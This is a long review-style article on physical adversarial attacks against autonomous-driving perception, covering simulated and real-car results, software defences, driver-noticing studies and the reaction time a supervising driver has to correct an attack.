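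*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this protects a car approaching an altered stop sign. Researchers had previously judged such attacks by how often the detector missed the sign, without measuring how the error affected braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues printed published attack patterns, including the detector version of Eykholt's, and filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They recorded how often the targeted detectors found the sign at each distance, then used those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller of the type OpenPilot uses.

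Across five pairings of attack and detector, the patterns hid the sign in 5% to 71% of images on average, but the simulated car never ran the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The 71% figure overstates the attack's effect because it averages nine ranges of distance, and in the five farthest the detector couldn't find an unaltered sign either. The attacks were weak at the distances that mattered for stopping. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one detector still found the altered sign in 90% of images between 15 and 20 metres.

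The team then redesigned the patterns to work at distances from which the car could still stop. With the new patterns, the car failed to stop at the sign in about 70% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the detector and speed.

The original attacks failed partly because the simulated car could brake hard. From 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 20 metres. At a gentler 3.4, it needs 36 metres, so it has to detect the sign while the sign is still small in the image. One of the original patterns never made the car run the sign when it could brake hard, with either system's tracking settings. With gentle braking, the same pattern made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's settings and 50% with those of Autoware, the other open-source driving system.

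The failure also did not extend to every kind of object. An earlier T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors, tested without redesign, led to collisions in 7% of runs at 25 mph and 80% at 35 mph. The detection rates came from real footage, but the driving was simulated, with cameras as the only source of detections. The simulation also dropped detections at random, whereas real misses probably come in clusters, which would make a tracker lose the sign more easily. The study may therefore underestimate how effective the original attacks are.

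### When other software overrules the network

Newer driving software often uses one network to turn images directly into a path or a steering command, but other code still checks the result. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what that code does during an attack. They used unmodified versions of three driving programs, NEAT, TCP and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA simulator. The attacker knew the network's internal values but nothing about the rest of the program.

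A patch on a straight road stopped all three vehicles. Random noise in the same place did not stop TCP, and neither did a patch made without correcting for the simulator's lighting.

Patches meant to change the vehicle's steering failed to send it left into the opposing lane or make it miss a right turn. They did fool the networks in TCP and NEAT, which predict waypoints, a short list of points for the vehicle to drive through. But both programs ignore waypoints that lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, and steer towards the target instead. Even when the researchers replaced the network's direction with a constant left turn, the vehicle stayed in its lane.

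TCP left its lane only after the team switched off these rules. NEAT still made the turn without them, probably because the controller that converts waypoints into steering absorbed the patch's weaker effect. Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rules alone make it impossible to steer TCP off course in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

No such rule prevented the stops. A GPS route determines where the vehicle should go, but not whether it is safe to keep moving.

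The tests favoured the attacker because the team turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch to keep its colours accurate. The failed attempts to steer the vehicle are therefore stronger evidence than the successful attempts to stop it. However, the team used only two locations, and the programs date from 2021 and 2022.

A patch that changes during the attack can counter the vehicle's course corrections, which a fixed patch can't do. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vehicle ahead of the victim carried a screen and tracked the victim's movement. If the victim began to turn back towards its intended route, the screen switched to a pattern that pushed the steering the other way.

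In the CARLA simulator, a changing patch took a newer driving program, SimLingo, to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, and did the same with a version of TCP. The earlier tests with a fixed patch used a different version of TCP, so the results don't directly conflict, but the new result shows that the failure of a fixed patch is weak evidence of safety against a changing one. The physical evidence is much more limited. In an indoor test on a small model car, the patterns turned the steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left and 13.1 degrees to the right, but the test didn't include a route to hijack.

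### Where errors disappear and where they grow

The systematic review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues covers 121 papers on attacks and defences and traces each type of attack from the sensor to its physical effect. Many of these causal chains depend on a condition that the original experiments did not test, most often that the vehicle gives the attacked sensor more weight than the others. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had evaluated only four on systems that combine sensors.

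The table sets some of the review's conditions beside the strongest physical or simulated results described so far.

| Chain | What it depends on | Strongest demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| False lane line → car leaves its lane | An error that lasts over many images | Real cars, at a prepared intersection and in a short mock lane |
| Camera phantom → needless braking | No other sensor prevents the braking | Real Tesla on closed roads |
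| LiDAR removal → collision | LiDAR outweighs the other sensors | Small self-driving vehicle at 5 km/h |
| Patch hides a pedestrian → collision | No other sensor detects the pedestrian | Simulation |
| False sideways movement → predicted cut-in → braking | A steady error that tracking and prediction both accept | Calculation from recorded drives |

Ordinary details of the planning software can also stop an attack. Apollo smooths each object's path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out can therefore fail on Apollo even if it works on a simpler research system. Apollo uses its neural prediction network only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings, so an attack designed against that network would often have no effect.

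Object tracking can also make small errors worse. In a test on recorded drives, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the car, along with the record of its movement. The new object had too little history, so the software stopped predicting where the real car would go.

In another test, a one-second delay in the LiDAR data caused a detector that combined it with camera images to miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. An error of less than a metre in the self-driving vehicle's estimate of its own position made another vehicle appear likely to accelerate towards it. The researchers put all three errors directly into the data. The tests show that errors can grow inside the software, but not that a physical attacker could reliably produce the initial error.

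### Software that looks for attacks

Consistency checks compare images over time and look for objects that appear suddenly, move impossibly or don't fit the scene. They work because many attacks are imprecise or intermittent. A printed patch is precise and constant, so it can pass these checks. Tracking lane lines over several images still let through many false lines made from sunlight. An attacker who knows the system checks movement can also try to make the false object move plausibly.

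Khan and colleagues found that 16 of 48 attack studies proposed comparing sensors as a defence, often without evidence that combining them would stop the attack in question. They also simulated a coordinated attack on a camera and a LiDAR in which both sensors supported the same phantom object, so a check for disagreement between them would not detect the attack.

A neural network can also learn to recognise attacks. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (*AD²*, 2026) trained one on simulated images from three overlapping cameras, using two consecutive frames from each. It classified the images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur from sound waves that shake the camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added digitally. It made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a different route, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics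 card.

That result applies to attacks the network had already seen in training. Older methods that learned only what normal images look like caught all the blur but none of the ghost objects, so a subtle new attack could be much harder to detect. A sticker or road patch may also be harder to detect, because it is a physical object that looks consistent from every camera.

As with the phantom detector GhostBusters, a small test can't show that false alarms never happen. If the true false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,800, a test with 1,780 normal samples would still have more than a one-in-three chance of producing no false alarms. At 20 checks a second, a rate of 1 in 1,800 would mean a false alarm about every 90 seconds.

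Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which background interference would disrupt. This is plausible for sound and electromagnetic attacks but doesn't apply to printed patterns, which an attacker can prepare in advance.

Sun and colleagues tested a different kind of defence against their changing patch. The defence smooths the parts of each image that have unusually sharp detail, where such patterns tend to be, and adds only about 11 milliseconds per image. It reduced successful hijackings from 13 of 14 routes to 9. In four of the five failed hijackings, however, the victim followed at least 98% of the attacker's route before drifting away near the end, so these figures overstate the protection.

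Detection also has to lead to a safe action. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks or stops the vehicle, but they leave this to future work. A controller that relies on the same corrupted images might not find a safe place to stop. If the vehicle stops whenever an attack is detected, an attacker could stop it just by triggering the detector.

### Attacks that exploit caution

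Some attackers may want the vehicle to stop. The patches that halted all three CARLA programs did this by fooling perception, as did the laser attack that held a small self-driving vehicle in front of a false wall. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Wan and colleagues that found a weakness in planning software. Ordinary objects in certain places made the software brake or take a detour even though they did not block the road. This can happen even when the vehicle perceives the objects correctly.

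Sahu and colleagues' simulations show both sides of caution. They drove two programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, along a 1.1-kilometre route. Only Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts risky actions. CARLA multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations:

*driving score = route completed × penalty*

A vehicle that finishes the route but hits one other vehicle scores 60, because its 100 points for finishing are multiplied by a collision penalty of 0.6. When the blur attack affected every image, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. When it blurred one image in every 11, about two a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser 70.

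Interfuser usually did better, but it scored 74 without any attack because it made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. It committed no violations on that run. These figures vary a lot by chance, and Interfuser even finished the route under several attacks.

A stopped vehicle risks a rear-end crash and can also block an intersection. Zhang, Luo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could combine several false perceptions to keep a vehicle there indefinitely, but they did not test this.

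### Whether the threat is overstated

Headlines about fooled detectors probably overstate the danger. In the 2023 tests, a pattern that hid a stop sign in 71% of images never made the car run the sign. Rules based on GPS stopped steering attacks that had fooled the network. Published methods for hiding signs mostly failed on production cars. Attackers on a real road would also have to cope with unknown software, changing light and other sensors.

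One counterargument is that these attacks often fail more because they are poorly designed than because the defence is strong. Wang and colleagues made stop-sign attacks work by accounting for braking distance, and Sun and colleagues overcame the vehicle's course corrections by making the attack respond to them. Both used simulated vehicles, so neither result shows that a commercial robotaxi would fail in the same way. But the protection that combined sensors provide also remains largely unmeasured for lack of tests.

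The critics are right that a detector's error rate is a poor measure of crash risk. The reply to them is strongest for camera-based systems with few independent checks, and weakest for vehicles that also use LiDAR, radar and detailed maps.

Research papers can't show whether anyone has carried out such an attack in the real world. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but that total doesn't separate attacks from ordinary errors. An investigator might also struggle to recognise an attack, because a projected image or a laser leaves no mark on the road and doesn't require breaking into the software. The lack of a well-known case is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

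UN Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to manage security risks in general. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must run a certified cybersecurity management system and show that the vehicle type is protected, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne. The rule has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024.

The regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, organisation or person (EUR-Lex, 2025). This is broad enough to include a road patch or a false laser echo, although the definition doesn't mention sensors. An amendment in force since January 2024 improved the regulation's explanations and examples of spoofing (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023). A British proposal from April 2026 would revise its tables of threats and countermeasures (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*,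 2026). The examples in the proposal's summary, such as spoofed messages, injected code and viruses, concern communications and stored data more than misleading road scenes.

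## Whether drivers notice an attack

If the software in a Level 2 car accepts a false perception, the driver is the last safeguard. Researchers who design attacks often describe them as stealthy, meaning that a driver is unlikely to intervene, and some run a small study to support the claim. Others leave the matter open. *SlowPerception* (2024), for example, describes an attack that uses projected patterns and leaves improving its stealth to future work.

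An attack can be stealthy because the driver doesn't see the pattern, sees it but thinks it harmless, or doesn't notice that the car is driving incorrectly. A driver may see a stained patch of road and assume it is harmless. Another may miss two strips of sunlight on the road but feel the car steer towards the kerb. In a hiding attack, the driver may notice something is wrong without seeing any pattern, because the pedestrian the car has failed to detect is in plain view.

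In most studies, a single question covers both whether people notice the pattern and whether they feel unsafe. If few say they would intervene, the answers alone don't show whether the rest overlooked the pattern or saw it and felt safe.

### Stains that people see but don't fear

Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people about the dirty road patch, the printed pattern that steers a car out of its lane. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. All had driving experience, and 79% had used a lane-centring system. The researchers told participants the survey was about road surfaces and did not mention attacks. Participants imagined that the system was steering and looked at still pictures of the driver's view at five moments, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane. For each picture, they said whether they would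 take over to avoid danger.

At one second, just before the patch begins to affect the steering, fewer than 25% of participants chose to take over, even for the most visible of the three versions. At 2.5 and 3 seconds, the figure was below 20% for that version and below 15% for the two fainter ones. The rate for the fainter versions was about the same as for the control, a plain patch, so some participants were reacting to what looked like an ordinary road repair.

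Because of the control, this is good evidence that the fainter patterns add little suspicion. It doesn't show that people failed to see them, because someone who saw every stain and judged the road safe would give the same answer as someone who saw none. Sato and colleagues also excluded people who would take over on the same road without a patch. That makes sense when studying an attack on people who like using lane centring, but it removed the most cautious drivers from the sample.

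They also used the one-second pictures to argue that pedestrians would not find the patch suspicious, since a pedestrian would see it from a similar distance. This argument is weaker because a pedestrian could find a patch odd enough to report without thinking it would affect a car.

Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, came closer to separating what people see from what they expect the car to do. They surveyed 100 American car owners, eight of whom had experience with automated driving. Participants, who weren't told that some of the pictures showed attacks, looked at a clean stop sign and an altered one, and at a road with and without the dirty patch. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how far they agreed that each picture showed a stop sign or clear lane lines. They also rated how well a car's AI would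 recognise the same things and whether it would drive safely there.

Participants gave the altered pictures clearly lower ratings, so they saw that something was different. On the road, they may have noticed the patch itself rather than its pattern, because the comparison picture had no patch. They also rated the AI lower than themselves. Even so, their average rating of the AI on the altered pictures was above the midpoint of 4. They trusted it more on the dirty road than at the altered stop sign, although the dirty road had caused a car to steer into a truck in every simulation run.

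Research on signs has found similar overconfidence. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues studied a maliciously altered stop sign in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*. *Human Perception of AI Capabilities in Identifying Malicious Roadway Signs* (2021) summarises an earlier result in which drivers overestimated the AI's ability to identify such a sign. Garcia, Chen and colleagues tested original signs, two kinds of attack and randomly scrambled images, and participants again rated the AI as less capable than themselves. These findings are compatible because people can read an altered stop sign almost perfectly, so an AI that they rate somewhat lower may still seem good enough.

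Zhang, Chen and Xiong then showed each participant one of two simulated drives, each about 11 seconds long. Forty-three people watched the dirty patch steer the car into an oncoming truck, and 57 watched the car run the altered stop sign without crashing. Participants wanted to take over in both cases, and more strongly after the crash. They did not believe an attack had caused either event. Their written answers suggest that they used their own driving experience to interpret the patch, for example as ice or a wet surface.

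The car's behaviour therefore worried people even though they did not recognise the attack. But they answered after watching the whole video, including any crash, so their answers don't show whether they would have noticed the problem early enough to prevent a crash. A driver can take the wheel without recognising an attack, but one who blames ice may soon switch the automation back on and has no reason to report the patch.

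### A cone that looks like a cone

Cao and colleagues designed a deformed traffic cone that camera and LiDAR detectors both miss, and surveyed 105 drivers about it. They used computer graphics to add four red cones to photographs of real roads: a normal one, the deformed one and two with broken shapes that the detectors still recognised. Participants said whether each object was a valid traffic cone. They also chose the cone with the strangest shape, or could say that none looked strange.

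About 60% of participants accepted the normal cone as valid, and about as many accepted the deformed one. Fewer accepted the broken cones, so the survey could detect at least some differences in shape. Participants were also least likely to pick the deformed cone as the strangest. However, about 40% rejected even the normal cone, probably because its colour and shading didn't match the photographs. If the graphics made every cone look slightly wrong, they could have masked a small difference between the normal and deformed cones.

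The answers also provide little evidence about safety. A driver who sees a cone in the lane has a reason to brake whether or not it looks genuine, but they have to notice that the car isn't slowing down, and showing people a picture of a cone can't test whether they would. An innocent appearance probably matters more before the car arrives, because someone might remove a strange object from the road.

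### Patterns on a dashboard screen

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, attacked adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In their main experiments, malicious software altered the camera images so that the vehicle ahead seemed farther away to the system. This is not a physical attack because the road is unchanged, so a driver looking through the windscreen would see nothing unusual. The driver might notice the alteration on a screen that displays the camera's images.

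The researchers had 30 people sit in the driver's seat of a parked car with OpenPilot and played recorded highway videos on its screen. All had driving experience, and 40% had driven an automated vehicle. After each video, the participants said whether they had noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control.

No participants said they would take over when they saw the two fainter versions of the pattern, and fewer than 20% did when the researchers enlarged a single frame. More than 75% said they would take over when they saw patches of random noise, so most participants were paying attention and were willing to say they would intervene. The zero is fairly informative despite the small sample, because if one person in ten could notice the faint pattern in a video, a group of 30 would all miss it only about 4% of the time.

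Zhou and colleagues also showed participants an image of a physical patch from earlier research, a large pattern that an attacker would put on the back of a truck. This time 80% said they would take over. This suggests that a conspicuous pattern can alarm people, which is an obstacle for physical attacks. But the researchers gave no takeover rate for a clean video or an ordinary truck, so it isn't clear how much of the 80% was due to the patch. Participants could also study the image at leisure, whereas a driver might glance at the truck for a second and take the pattern for advertising.

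It is also uncertain how often drivers would look at the screen. The paper reports that 99% of participants preferred to look at it while driving, which is impossible with 30 people, since 29 would be 97% and all 30 would be 100%. What people say in a parked car also doesn't reliably predict where they look on a highway.

The outcome of a simulated attack can depend on what the simulation assumes drivers will notice. Zhou and colleagues' simulation included several safety measures, among them a driver who intervened when the average change to the image exceeded a threshold. With automatic emergency braking disabled, the attack caused a collision in 82.6% of runs when the threshold was 2% or higher. The collision rate fell to 20.4% at a threshold of 1% and to zero at 0.5%. The user study supports a fairly high threshold for a pattern on a small screen, but it can't establish one for a real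 object on the road.

### The sunlight study as signal detection

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, the retitled 2026 version of a paper by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, tests whether people notice false lane lines made of sunlight. The researchers showed videos to 60 licensed drivers, 88% of them under 28, and recorded their responses while each video was playing. They told participants that the study was about driving videos in different weather and excluded anyone who had guessed its real purpose.

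Participants watched simulated drives along a straight town road and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. The weather was either clear or overcast with wet ground. While false lines were present, 80% of participants raised no alert in clear weather, and 85% raised none on the wet road.

Most drivers raised no alert whatever was on the road, including 86% in clear weather without any false lines. The figures above therefore don't show that four out of five drivers can't see the attack.

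| Clear weather | Pressed the space bar | Did not press |
|---|---|---|
| False lines present | 20% (hits) | 80% (misses) |
| No false lines | 14% (false alarms) | 86% (correct silence) |

Signal detection theory is a method for separating how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Its measure of sensitivity, called d-prime, is:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

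The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 20% of the curve lies more than 0.84 standard deviations below the middle, so z(20%) is −0.84. In the same way, z(14%) is −1.08. The sensitivity is therefore:

*d′ = −0.84 − (−1.08) = 0.24*

A value of zero means people can't tell the situations apart. At 0.24, someone who watched both videos and had to choose the one with the false lines would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

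The calculation also shows why a miss rate means little without a control. If the same people had been nervous enough to press the space bar in half of the clean videos, then with the same sensitivity of 0.24 they would have pressed it in about 59% of the videos with false lines. Their miss rate would have fallen from 80% to 41% without any improvement in their ability to tell the two kinds of video apart.

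MohajerAnsari and colleagues argue from the similarity of the 80% and the 86%, which is the right comparison, but the sensitivity is uncertain. If 60 people watched each video, the gap between 20% and 14% is only about four people, and a rough 95% range for d-prime runs from −0.3 to 0.8. That range includes both pure guessing and a modest ability to notice the lines.

The scoring may also have made people look less sensitive than they were. A response to the attack counted only if it came while the false lines were present, but an alert in the control video counted at any time. If the lines were present for a third of the video and false alarms were equally likely throughout, the false alarm rate for a period of that length would be about 5% instead of 14%, and d-prime would rise to about 0.8. A person choosing between the two videos would then be right about 72% of the time, well above guessing,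 though most drivers would still raise no alert.

The wet-road result is harder to interpret because the researchers gave no alert rate for the wet road without false lines. If people also pressed the space bar less often on the wet road without the lines, the higher miss rate may not be due to how visible the lines were.

Even if the calculation were perfect, the meaning of a miss would be unclear. Participants reported what seemed abnormal, so someone who saw two bright strips and correctly took them for sunlight had no reason to press anything. The study therefore measured whether the lines looked strange, which is what matters to an attacker who hopes to avoid suspicion, but it can't show how many people never saw them.

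The study also left out the car's reaction to the attack. The attack works by misleading OpenPilot, but the simulator's own cautious driving program controlled the car in these videos. Participants therefore had to notice the lines on the road without a swerve to warn them.

### What pictures and slow videos leave out

These studies made the patterns easier to notice than they would be on a real road. Participants had one task and no passengers, phones or traffic to distract them. Many answered a direct question about the picture that contained the pattern. The cars in the sunlight videos moved at 8 to 10 km/h. A car takes about 11 seconds to pass a 30-metre line at 10 km/h, but about 2 seconds at 35 mph (56 km/h). A driver who has used lane centring for months without trouble may not be looking at the road surface during those 2 seconds.

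Other features of the studies could have reduced the number of interventions. A person at a computer risks nothing by missing an attack. A small picture may hide details that a driver would see through the windscreen, and a still picture can't show how a pattern changes as the car approaches. People paid a few dollars to do a survey may answer carelessly, although Zhang, Chen and Xiong included a question to check that participants had watched the video.

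The largest omission is the car's own movement. How much it would help drivers notice an attack depends on what the attack makes the car do. Drivers would probably notice hard braking, even if they couldn't explain it, but an attack that hides an object from the car may cause no sudden movement.

A steering attack lies between those extremes, because the drift starts slowly and grows roughly with the cube of the time. A car that touches a highway lane line after 0.9 seconds has moved only about 9 centimetres, an eighth of the distance, in the first 0.45 seconds. Cao and colleagues treat deviations of up to 10 centimetres from the lane centre as normal for smooth driving, so a driver watching the road might see nothing unusual during the first half of the attack.

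A driver holding the wheel could notice an attack sooner. OpenPilot can change the steering angle by up to 25 degrees in a second, and the driver may feel the wheel turn before seeing the car drift. None of the surveys or videos included this cue, so they don't measure how many drivers would respond to it.

These studies could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often drivers notice an attack. Distracted drivers probably notice fewer strange patterns than people who have nothing else to look at. But a driver who misses the pattern could still notice the car's movement, which most of the studies excluded. If 80% of participants miss a pattern, it does not follow that 80% of drivers would let the car leave its lane.

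Studies of automation failures can help show whether drivers would notice an attack, even when no attacker is involved. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), for example, examined silent failures with 48 drivers who owned or knew driver-assistance systems and had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year.

In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues studied attacks in a driving simulator, where researchers can measure what drivers do instead of what they say they would do. They varied the type of attack, the reliability of the automation and whether the system gave explanations. In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations seemed to depend on the attack. The simulated car was at Level 3, and the same attack could produce a different result at Level 2, where the driver has to watch the road throughout.

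## Whether a driver can react in time

A driver who notices an attack and acts on it still has to wait for the car to respond, because turning the wheel doesn't stop a drift at once. With that delay included, a rescue is possible when:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the car to respond < time from the first usable cue until harm is unavoidable*

A usable cue is anything that lets the driver tell that the car needs correcting. A stained patch of road may be visible for several seconds, but a driver who thinks it is a repair has no usable cue until the car starts to drift.

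### A drift out of the lane

Suppose a car again has 0.9 metres to spare on each side of its lane, but a false lane line now makes it accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared. The sideways distance is:

*distance = ½ × acceleration × time²*

The car therefore reaches the edge of the lane after √(2 × 0.9 / 2), or about 0.95 seconds. By then it is moving sideways at 1.9 metres per second.

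The driver has to start steering back well before that. If the driver corrects with the same sideways acceleration, the car will drift as far again before it stops moving sideways. The driver must therefore begin correcting within the first 0.45 metres of drift, which takes 0.67 seconds. Steering back twice as hard extends the limit only to 0.77 seconds.

The driver has 1.2 seconds to begin the same correction if there are two metres of clear shoulder beyond the lane line, but still only about 0.67 seconds if an oncoming lorry is close to the line.

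OpenPilot's developers limit its steering so that the car does not change its path too quickly for a driver to respond safely, according to comma.ai's *Safety*, a page of OpenPilot's documentation. The limits follow international standards and allow the car to move one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. That is slightly faster than the drift in the example, so a drift within the limits can still leave the driver less than a second to correct it.

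### How much time other attacks leave

A misread speed limit usually leaves the driver more time to react. If a car mistakes a 35 mph sign for an 85 mph one and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it takes about 11 seconds to reach 85 mph. A driver who brakes after 2.5 seconds will have reached only 46 mph. That speed may be harmless on a straight, empty road but dangerous just before a sharp bend, so the time available to react depends mostly on what is ahead.

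When a car brakes for a phantom, the main danger is a collision from behind. Suppose it is travelling at 72 km/h and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, with another car 30 metres behind. The supervising driver overrides the braking after *T* seconds and holds the new speed. If the driver behind eventually brakes equally hard to match that speed, the gap between the cars shrinks by:

*gap lost = deceleration × T × reaction time of the driver behind*

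If the driver behind takes 2.2 seconds to react, the supervising driver has 30 / (6 × 2.2), or about 2.3 seconds, to override the braking. If the driver behind takes 4 seconds, this time falls to 1.25 seconds. If the driver behind reacts within 1.5 seconds, the cars don't collide even if the first car brakes to a stop.

To override the braking, the supervising driver also has to conclude that the road is clear and press the accelerator, which would be the worst response if the obstacle were real. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an online article, warns that responses requiring thought rather than reflex can take tens of seconds.

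As with the pedestrian hidden from LiDAR, the driver may see a hidden obstacle long before there is any sign that the car has missed it. National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) gives a formula for the distance a driver needs to stop:

*distance = 0.278 × V × t + 0.039 × V² / a*

Here *V* is the speed in km/h, *t* is the reaction time in seconds and *a* is the deceleration in m/s². Drivers surprised by an obstacle on a road with good grip brake at 5.4 m/s² on average. At 100 km/h, braking at that rate takes 72 metres, while braking more gently at 3 m/s² takes 130 metres.

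Suppose a broken-down lorry comes into view 200 metres ahead, and the driver must start braking hard within 4.6 seconds to avoid hitting it. A car that had detected the lorry and planned to brake gently would not slow down for the first 2.5 seconds, so the driver has no evidence that their own car has missed it until the last 2.1 seconds.

The strongest visual cue during that time is looming, the growth of the lorry's image as the car approaches. At a constant speed, the image grows four times as fast each time the distance halves. Safe-D (2021), an American road-safety research programme, modelled how drivers respond, using records of real crashes and near-crashes and a simulator experiment on silent failures. Models based on looming predicted the responses better than models based on a standard reaction time.

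Automation can make drivers slower to react to looming. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which drivers reacted more slowly when adaptive cruise control failed to brake than when they were driving themselves. One explanation is that drivers expect some looming before the car brakes, so they ignore it at first.

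| False perception | First usable cue | What the driver must do | Time limit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lane line | The car drifts | Steer back | 0.67 seconds |
| Misread speed limit | The car accelerates | Brake | Usually several seconds, depending on the road ahead |
| Phantom obstacle | The car brakes | Override the braking | 2.3 seconds |
| Hidden obstacle | The car doesn't begin to brake | Brake hard | 2.1 seconds |

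These limits would change with the speed, road and traffic. But the false lane line leaves so little time that even a driver watching the road closely could react too late.

### Where the 2.5-second figure comes from

Attack researchers often compare such limits with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which they describe as average. Sato and colleagues used this figure as the time limit for the dirty road patch. They took it from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to react. They acknowledge that it describes braking rather than steering, and that drivers using automation would probably take longer. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also uses 2.5 seconds as the "average" reaction time of its simulated driver.

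AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials, also uses 2.5 seconds to calculate how far ahead drivers must be able to see, for example over the top of a hill. A road designed for the average driver would be unsafe for slower drivers, so AASHTO (1994) recommended a value above the average that would cover nearly all drivers. According to Trafitec's *Nordic Human Factors Guidelines Reaktionstid* (2023), 2.5 seconds was chosen to match the 85th to 90th percentile in a 1971 field study of drivers in unexpected situations. The German standard is 2 seconds, so the exact number is partly convention.

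Measured averages are much lower. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which combines four braking studies, reports that drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to respond to an unexpected object, and that 95% responded within 2 seconds. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) uses data from a large study that recorded people's everyday driving. In crashes and near-crashes, drivers reacted in 1.3 seconds on average, and 90% reacted within 2.2 seconds. The paper recommends 2.2 seconds as the new value for road design.

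An attack that takes two seconds would therefore pass the 2.5-second test even though many drivers would already have reacted. The dirty road patch is more likely to succeed before a driver reacts, because it took only 0.903 seconds on average. In the track tests that Savolainen and colleagues list, even drivers who knew an object was coming took about 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to brake. A driver who reacted that quickly to the patch would have hardly any time left to reverse the drift.

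This evidence does not establish 2.5 seconds as a safe upper limit for someone supervising automation. The distances in AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways* (2019) are meant for "reasonably competent and alert drivers", and the studies behind such figures mostly involved people who were driving the car themselves. Supervising drivers may have their feet away from the pedals and must first decide whether the car is already responding to the problem. The National Academies warn against treating 2.5 seconds as a fixed human attribute. Their figures for unexpected obstacles are 1.6 seconds in good visibility and at least 5 seconds in poor visibility.

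Drivers could also react faster by steering than these braking figures suggest, because a driver who feels the wheel turn can resist at once. Studies of steering failures are therefore a better guide to reaction times in lane attacks.

### Steering failures without a warning

Mole and colleagues studied silent steering failures in a driving simulator. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised an automated car as it followed bends at 18 mph on a road 3 metres wide. They kept their hands loosely on the wheel. In every 15-second trial, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little. If nobody intervened, it would leave the road between 2.2 and 19.5 seconds later, which for the slowest failures was after the trial had ended. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

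They reacted faster when the failure was more urgent. The results of the 19 people in the analysis imply that, on average:

*reaction time ≈ 0.64 × time before the car would leave the road − 0.33 seconds*

The calculated reaction time is 1.1 seconds for the fastest failure, which allowed 2.23 seconds, and about 2.7 seconds for one that allowed 4.68 seconds. In the slower failure, the driver took longer to react but still had a larger safety margin. The reaction times may differ because people respond once the visible error has built up enough over time, so a small error has to last longer before they react.

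The formula doesn't apply to the 0.95-second drift in the example. It would predict a reaction in under 0.3 seconds, which is implausibly quick for recognising and correcting an unexpected error. The fastest failure tested left drivers more than twice as much time.

Participants left the road only nine times, in about 0.25% of trials, but they had almost ideal conditions. They knew that failures would occur, looked ahead throughout and met no traffic. The simulator also treated the car as a single point, so a real car's wheels might have crossed the edge of the road in some trials counted as successful. On the other hand, the simulator didn't move, so participants could not feel the car begin to drift.

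The researchers used the results to predict how other drivers would perform. They assumed that taking over less than half a second before the car would leave the road was too late. For a failure that allowed 2 seconds, the model predicted that the car would leave the road in 1.3% of cases. The figure rose to 4.4% when the driver was also listening for particular letters in a stream of speech, a task that delayed the response and made the first steering correction about 12% smaller.

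Surprise affected the predictions much more. Mole and colleagues considered a car that stops turning on a typical British bend, which would leave the driver 1.6 seconds on a rural road and 2.7 seconds on a motorway. If drivers took one second longer than in the experiment, more than 75% of these failures would take the car out of its lane. That figure is a calculation rather than an observed crash rate. A meta-analysis of takeover studies that Mole and colleagues cite gives some support for the extra second, since drivers facing an unpredictable takeover were about a second slower than those who had already experienced one.

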